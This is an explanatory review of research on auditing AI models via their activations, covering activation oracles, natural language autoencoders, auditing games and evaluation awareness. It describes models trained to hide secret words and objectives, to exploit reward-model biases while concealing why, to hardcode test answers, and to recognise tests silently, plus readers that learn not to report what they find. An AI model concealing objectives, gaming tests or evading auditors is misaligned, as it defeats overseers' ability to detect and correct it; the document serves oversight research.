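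Both projects test whether a reader can recover a text of at most 64 words or word fragments. An auditor on the sealed hardware would already have the prompt, and would want to know what the target had concluded from it. The small readers also already had the concepts they needed, because a model with four billion parameters can understand a news item or a film review. A more relevant test would give the target problems that the reader can't solve, and see whether the reader could report the target's answers and reasons from the target's activations. Results from linear probes suggest that it could report an answer in a familiar form. Reporting a reason that involves unfamiliar concepts may be much harder, and the understanding argument is mainly about such cases.

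Experiments in which the overseer sees only behaviour do include a real capability gap. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) gave models skill ratings like those of chess players and studied games between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent. In one game, the overseer looks for a backdoor in code. The wider the gap in general capability, the less often the overseer won. Neither these games nor the experiments on small readers show whether white-box access slows that decline, because the overseers in the games didn't read activations and the small readers had no opponent trying to hide anything.

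### Can an auditor trust a copy of the suspect?

If the best readers are copies of the target model, they might share its hidden objective and give false answers about it. Training a copy as an oracle might not remove the objective, and checking whether it had would require another auditor.

A copy can also fail without intending to deceive. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide a secret word, then trained oracles on those models' activations. An oracle trained on one model's activations became worse at finding that model's word, though they had expected it to specialize in that model. The figures below are for models that gave helpful hints and were fine-tuned only on the word game.

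| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model, before it learned a secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

The effect was weaker for models that had learned to refuse questions about the word, and these models were harder for all the oracles to read. A linear probe could still find the secret inside the failing oracles, but they had learned not to report it. They may have learned to ignore the word because it left a trace in every activation during training and was never the answer to a question. An oracle could learn to ignore a hidden objective in the same way if the objective affected all of a model's activations.

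The best oracle in this experiment was made from the model before it learned the secret. Karvonen and colleagues also trained oracles on original models and used them on fine-tuned versions, but their oracles scored much lower, at 21 per cent on secret words. An auditor should probably expect a score closer to theirs. They used a different model, and nine-tenths of the fine-tuning data for its secret-keeping versions was ordinary conversation, which makes a secret harder to spot.

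This suggests that the rivals could build the reader from an early version of the frontier model. Its representations might still be close to the finished model's, as Llama-3-8B's were to Llama-3.1-8B's. It might also predate the hidden objective, though nobody can say in advance when during training such an objective would arise. But the developer would have to hand over the early version, and the other side would have to believe that it was genuine and had no hidden objective of its own. Frontier developers also change their models far more after initial training than these experiments did, so an early version might be a poor reader of the finished one.

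The rivals could instead train an adapter for the old public model that both already trust. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* found that a reader trained on one target could read another after researchers trained only a new adapter, scoring 0.346 on Llama-3.1-8B instead of 0.369. The rivals could therefore test the reader on other models beforehand and train only the adapter on the sealed hardware. The public model would have no trained tendency to protect the target, but the adapter would still be trained on the target's activations and might learn to ignore anything present in all of them.

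## How can an auditor tell whether a reading of activations is true?

Whichever reader the two rivals choose, they will have to decide whether to believe the score or text it gives them. A reading helps a weak auditor only if checking it is easier than producing it. The factor 89 meets that condition, because one division confirms it. But if a reader describes one of the frontier model's activations as "suspicion that this is a test", the auditor has nothing to compare the description with, because nobody has a record of what the model suspects. In place of such a record, researchers have tried rebuilding the activation from the text, changing the activation and watching what the model does, hiding a known fact in a model for the reader to find, and measuring whether the reader's confidence matches its accuracy.

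### Rebuilding an activation from its description

An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and then restore it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose compressed form is a passage of English. Each autoencoder is built from two copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and describes it in up to about 500 words or word fragments. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and estimates the activation from the description.

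Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to close estimates, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its estimates closer. If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the estimate, training tries to minimise

L = 𝔼‖h − R(z)‖²,

which is the average squared distance between activation and estimate. Nobody has to label anything, so the method avoids the shortage of known answers that limits probes.

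The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/𝔼‖h − h̄‖², where L is the average squared error of the reconstructions and h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the score is 0.7. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

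A weak auditor could easily compare the two lists of numbers, but would need substantial computing power to run the reconstructor first. In most of the experiments, the reconstructor was about two-thirds of the target model itself. Training also takes a lot of computation. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took 16 AI chips a day and a half. Reading every word of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand words or word fragments.

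A high score also doesn't make a description true. The two copies could develop a private code, using wording to carry information that no outsider would notice. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now train both copies on readable summaries first. To look for codes, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly. They still think enough training would probably produce a code.

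Another weakness is that the score weights information by how much it changes the activation, which may have little to do with how much it matters to an auditor. If a hidden objective accounted for 1 per cent of the variation in a model's activations, leaving it out of a description would lower the score by only about 0.01. At a score of 0.7, the descriptions already leave out 30 per cent of the variation.

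### Descriptions that contain falsehoods

The descriptions often include false statements, known as confabulations. After Claude Opus 4.6 read a line of verse about a carrot, the verbalizer's description included a quoted phrase about "wearing my white jacket" that wasn't in the prompt. For a passage on Korean historical records, the description included the name of a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

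Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, compare such descriptions with the original texts. Statements about a text's theme were right more often than those about its details, and statements repeated in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. But the rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

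They also tried to use the reconstructor to check one statement at a time, by deleting a statement from a description and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true statement worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual descriptions were so noisy that they call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

A weak auditor can easily check a description's statements about the prompt, because it has the prompt, and Haiku 4.5 did this for a larger model. The rivals need to check statements about what the model has concluded or intends, and there is no text to compare those with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their results on confabulation cover only statements about the input. The error rate for statements about the model's reasoning could be higher or lower.

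A doubtful description can still lead to evidence that is easy to check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations kept mentioning the user's supposed native language, often before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers guessed that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English and left the replies untranslated. They searched the data and found such examples.

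In that case the description worked much like a certificate, because the cause was hard to find but easy to confirm. The confirmation came from the training data, though, which an outside auditor might not have.

### Editing the description and watching the model

An auditor can also test a description by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the descriptions suggested that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" throughout the description.

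They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, which gave a direction Δ. They then changed the model's activation h to

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. Without it, the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". With it, one version ended in "a ferocious mouse". At sufficient strength the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked in only about half of attempts, and some of the other lines made little sense.

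This is evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the description to say even numbers earned a penalty. The resulting change to the activations produced more odd answers than a random change did, although the edit hadn't added the word "odd" or any number. The behaviour was fragile, and the experiment didn't replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

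A weak auditor could carry out such a test, because editing a sentence and reading the next line take little skill. But it must know what behavior to expect if the description is true. A plan to rhyme with "rabbit" should affect a word in the next line, but an intention to betray users once nobody is watching would have no visible effect until the model believed that nobody was watching. The auditor could try to create that belief by editing a description, but it would then rely on the reconstructor to translate the edit correctly.

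A failed test is also weak evidence that a reading is false. About half of the attempts to change the rhyme failed, even though other research had found the same kind of planning in an earlier Claude model. An auditor who edited a description of a hidden objective and saw no effect couldn't tell whether the description was wrong or the edit had failed to change the objective.

### Beliefs that nobody can observe

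When researchers can't observe a belief, they can vary the conditions that should affect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each of Opus 4.6's replies and counted the model as aware if any description referred to a test. Measured awareness exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. In ordinary coding sessions, the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged.

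These changes are in the expected direction, but they don't show that any one reading is correct. On a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own words did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare sets of conditions.

To check individual readings, an auditor needs a model whose beliefs are known independently of those readings. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to build one from Qwen3.5-27B in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that write the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most mentions of tests from the model's written reasoning but kept the symbol. An auditor could then use the symbol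 as the correct answer when testing methods that read only the activations.

They tested probes, activation oracles and a third method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. They built all three on the original model, so none had learned what the symbol meant. They then used each method to predict the symbol from activations that came before it. The median scores across four sets of prompts were 0.66 for the best probe, 0.72 for the best version of the lens and 0.63 for the best oracle question, where 0.5 is chance.

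Some individual scores were much higher but misleading. One probe scored 0.93 on a set of reasoning problems but no better than chance on the other three sets. Every prompt in the set where it scored well began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with a score of 0.97.

The symbol is an imperfect record of the model's belief. It appeared on nearly all the questions from one multiple-choice exam, but on only 5 per cent of prompts from a safety test of harmful requests. When the system prompt told the model that it was being evaluated, the symbol appeared on 94 per cent of the safety-test prompts. So the model seems to have recognised exams more readily than safety tests. Even so, the methods failed on a fairly easy version of the problem, in which the model's own output reveals its belief a little later. Donnelly and colleagues did not test natural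 language autoencoders.

For the rivals, averages over many transcripts might be enough, since they want a verdict on a whole model. But comparing averages requires one set of transcripts in which the suspected belief or objective should be stronger than in another. Researchers can create such sets for a model's belief that it is being tested, by making a test look more or less like one, but nobody knows which prompts would strengthen an objective they haven't identified.

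### Auditing games

In 2021, Hubinger proposed a game for evaluating auditing methods. An attacker alters a language model so that it breaks a stated specification. An auditor receives only the altered model and has to find and describe the fault. A judge who knows what the attacker did scores the description. The attacker can see what the auditor plans to do, and tries to plant the largest fault that the auditor will miss.

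One reader worried about false alarms, in which an auditor reports a fault that may be real but isn't the planted one. For example, if a model is supposed to complete text as an average person would, the auditor might report that it doesn't know a paperclip is bigger than a staple. Another reader asked how automated auditing could ever fail conclusively, since researchers could always say that an auditor trained with ten times the computing power would succeed. Hubinger replied that they would at least learn which attacks defeated the current auditor. Researchers therefore can't tell from a failure in the game alone whether the auditor lacked capability or a suitable method.

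Samuel Marks and colleagues played a version of the game in 2025. They trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then taught the variant to exploit 47 of these biases, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model behaved oddly because it was trying to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

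Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents. These agents could win using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into many separate features, but only if it had been trained on the same invented documents. The autoencoder may have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their natural language autoencoder on general text without the invented documents. In a typical successful run, the auditing agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read descriptions that linked it to known biases in reward models. The table compares the success rates from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) with those from the original game and from *AuditBench*.

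| Auditor | Target | What the auditor had | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four human teams (Marks and colleagues) | Variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 | Different access for different teams | 3 of 4 teams |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | The same variant | A natural language autoencoder, no training data | 12–15% of runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | The same variant | No natural language autoencoder or training data | Under 3% |
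| Claude Haiku 4.5 (*AuditBench*) | 56 variants of Llama 3.3 70B | Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (*AuditBench*) | The same 56 variants | The best black-box tool | 58.0% |

The rates aren't comparable across games, because the secrets and the rules for winning differed. Within the Anthropic game, the autoencoder made a large difference. But no auditor in the table was clearly weaker than its target. Sonnet 4.6 is much newer and stronger than Haiku 3.5, and Haiku 4.5 is probably stronger than Llama 3.3 70B. The autoencoder also started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained the target's knowledge of the invented documents. These games therefore don't test whether an auditor can find a secret in a stronger model, which is what the rivals have to do.

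The autoencoder's success also depended on which layer it read. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias. When the layer was two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions often mentioned individual habits, such as the chocolate, but never the idea that connected them. An auditor wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

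A success rate of 12 to 15 per cent would be more useful if correct reports were easy to recognise. At that rate, 15 to 18 independent runs would have about a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one correct report, but they would also produce a dozen or more wrong ones. In the experiment, a grader that had the answer identified the correct reports, whereas the rivals would have to identify them without it.

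### Finding the right hypothesis

*AuditBench* provides some evidence on whether finding or checking is harder in an audit. Its targets had 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and inventing citations about AI safety. The investigator worked with each target until it had written about 25,000 words or word fragments, then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the behaviour.

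Some tools revealed strong evidence that the investigator failed to use. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never guessed the behaviour. *AuditBench* concludes that it is easy to verify whether evidence supports a hypothesis, but hard to generate the right hypothesis from so many possibilities.

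This supports the first premise of the checking argument, at least for behaviour that shows up in replies. Anyone who suspects that a model flatters its users can check by asking it a few questions. It counts against the second premise, because an auditor that receives only the weights has to come up with the hypothesis itself.

White-box tools can sometimes suggest a hypothesis the investigator lacks. One group of target models criticised proposed AI laws but otherwise behaved normally. On one of these models, the investigator discovered the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle.

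Other tools misled the investigator. When the researchers shifted the targets' activations in a direction associated with honesty, the targets often confessed to faults they didn't have. The investigator couldn't check these confessions and followed the false leads, and its overall success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. Its average success rate across all tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest targets, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and then received simple training in how to avoid confessing. The average was 22.2 per cent on the hardest targets, which had learned from example conversations and then received training that also penalised confessions. On this harder group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who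 wanted to deceive the other side would presumably train its model in the way that was harder to detect.

### Does the reader know when it is right?

An activation reader that is often wrong would still be useful if its confidence showed which answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* tested this on models that hide a secret word. A confidence score is well calibrated if answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. The study compared five ways to get such a score, using 6,000 samples per method on each of four oracles.

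The simplest way to gauge the oracle's confidence is to ask it for a rating from 0 to 100. Another is to ask the original question twenty times, with some randomness, and use the share of responses that give the most common answer. A third, forced choice, requires a list of possible answers. The auditor calculates the probability the oracle assigns to each word on the list and picks the most probable.

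The last three columns of the table give the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Oracle | Named the word unaided | Picked it from 20 words | Stated confidence | Agreement of 20 answers | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
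| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether their answers were right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, although it was wrong in nearly four cases out of five. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. In one pair of samples, it stated 100 per cent confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, while repeated sampling put confidence at 75 per cent for the right answer and 10 per cent for the wrong one.

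Here too, testing a hypothesis was easier than producing one. All four oracles were better at picking the word from a list than at naming it. When they failed to name it, they usually wrote something generic, such as "secret" or "password". On those samples, they still picked the right word from the list between a third and half of the time. The oracles had information that they didn't express until the right answer was among their options.

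However, the list in this experiment always contained the right word. An auditor whose list left out the true objective would still get one of the listed answers, and would have to notice that the oracle's confidence in it was low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* describes the case without a list or labelled examples as the hardest and the most important for auditing. It suggests ranking the oracle's answers by confidence and checking the top ones by hand. That works for a secret word, but it leaves open how an auditor would check a statement about a model's intentions by hand.

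Relying on confidence scores also means assuming that the reader hasn't learned to withhold what it finds. The oracles with blind spots, described earlier, had learned to leave out whatever secret was present throughout their training. Bersia and Gaintseva found that these oracles were often still confident when they gave the wrong word. Asking the same oracle twenty times could therefore produce the same wrong answer twenty times.

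These blind spots were narrow. Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and one trained on a model hiding "moon" did the reverse. So a reader can pass a test on one planted secret and miss another in the same activations. The rivals could compare several readers with different training, since a disagreement would expose a blind spot they didn't all share.

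### Planted faults and natural ones

Most of this evidence comes from faults that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than faults that arise naturally. *AuditBench* cites research showing that narrow additional training makes easily interpreted changes to only a small part of a model's representations. An objective that developed gradually over all of training might be spread more widely. The difference between 51.3 and 22.2 per cent shows that results depend heavily on how a fault got into the model, and nobody knows which kind of planted fault is most like a natural one.

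Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 against his earlier view that studying internals was the only realistic way to make reliable safeguards for powerful AI. The usual argument for studying internals is that a deceptive model would find it harder to fake its computation than to tell its overseers what they want to hear. Nanda accepts that judging a model by its words is seriously flawed, but thinks the tools for reading internals are just as flawed, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. The tools miss part of what an activation contains, and researchers have no known right answers to check their readings against. Networks also seem to contain many messy special-purpose heuristics alongside their clearer structure. Nobody can say whether understanding 99 per cent of a network would rule out deception in the rest.

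Nanda is more hopeful that such tools could show that a model is misaligned, but thinks a failure to find anything is weak evidence that it is safe. The audits described earlier have the same limit, since one example can prove that a problem exists but a failed search can't prove that there are none. Nanda also allows that large numbers of AI researchers might produce better methods before superintelligence arrives.

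Nanda recommends reading a model's internals as one defence among several. An unreliable activation reader still helps if it catches faults that other methods miss. Suppose prompting misses a hidden objective 40 per cent of the time and an activation reader misses it 70 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 28 per cent of the time. If the reader catches only what prompting also catches, both miss it 40 per cent of the time.

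Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to solving practical problems directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, partly because models can now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Auditors who rely on what a model writes may therefore see less. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

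### Would anyone act on a true reading?

Even a correct reading might not persuade anyone. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* describes a hypothetical tool that reads a model's activations and reports that an action would have very bad consequences, and that the model probably intends them. People can't see how the action would cause those consequences, even after an explanation. The post argues that decision-makers wouldn't take costly steps because of such a report, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the method. They would want to see the model do something they could recognise as wrong.

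Verifying a reading is a serious problem for the rivals, because the developer has every reason to dispute one that would keep its model off the market. Redwood Research suggests using internals to find an input on which the model visibly misbehaves. The auditor could then replace the disputed reading with the claim that such an input exists, which anyone could check by running the model on that input. This wouldn't help with a model whose harmful actions are too subtle for people to recognise. The auditor would also have to show that it hadn't searched too hard, since enough searching might make any model look misaligned.

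The post also suggests that people could commit in advance, perhaps by contract, to act on a certain kind of reading. This suggestion fits the rivals' situation better. The two sides could agree on the reader and the threshold before the frontier model enters the sealed hardware, and test the reader on models in which each side has planted faults. Each side would also want to know how often the reader wrongly flags a model with nothing hidden in it. The auditing games provide little evidence on that, because every target model had something hidden in it.
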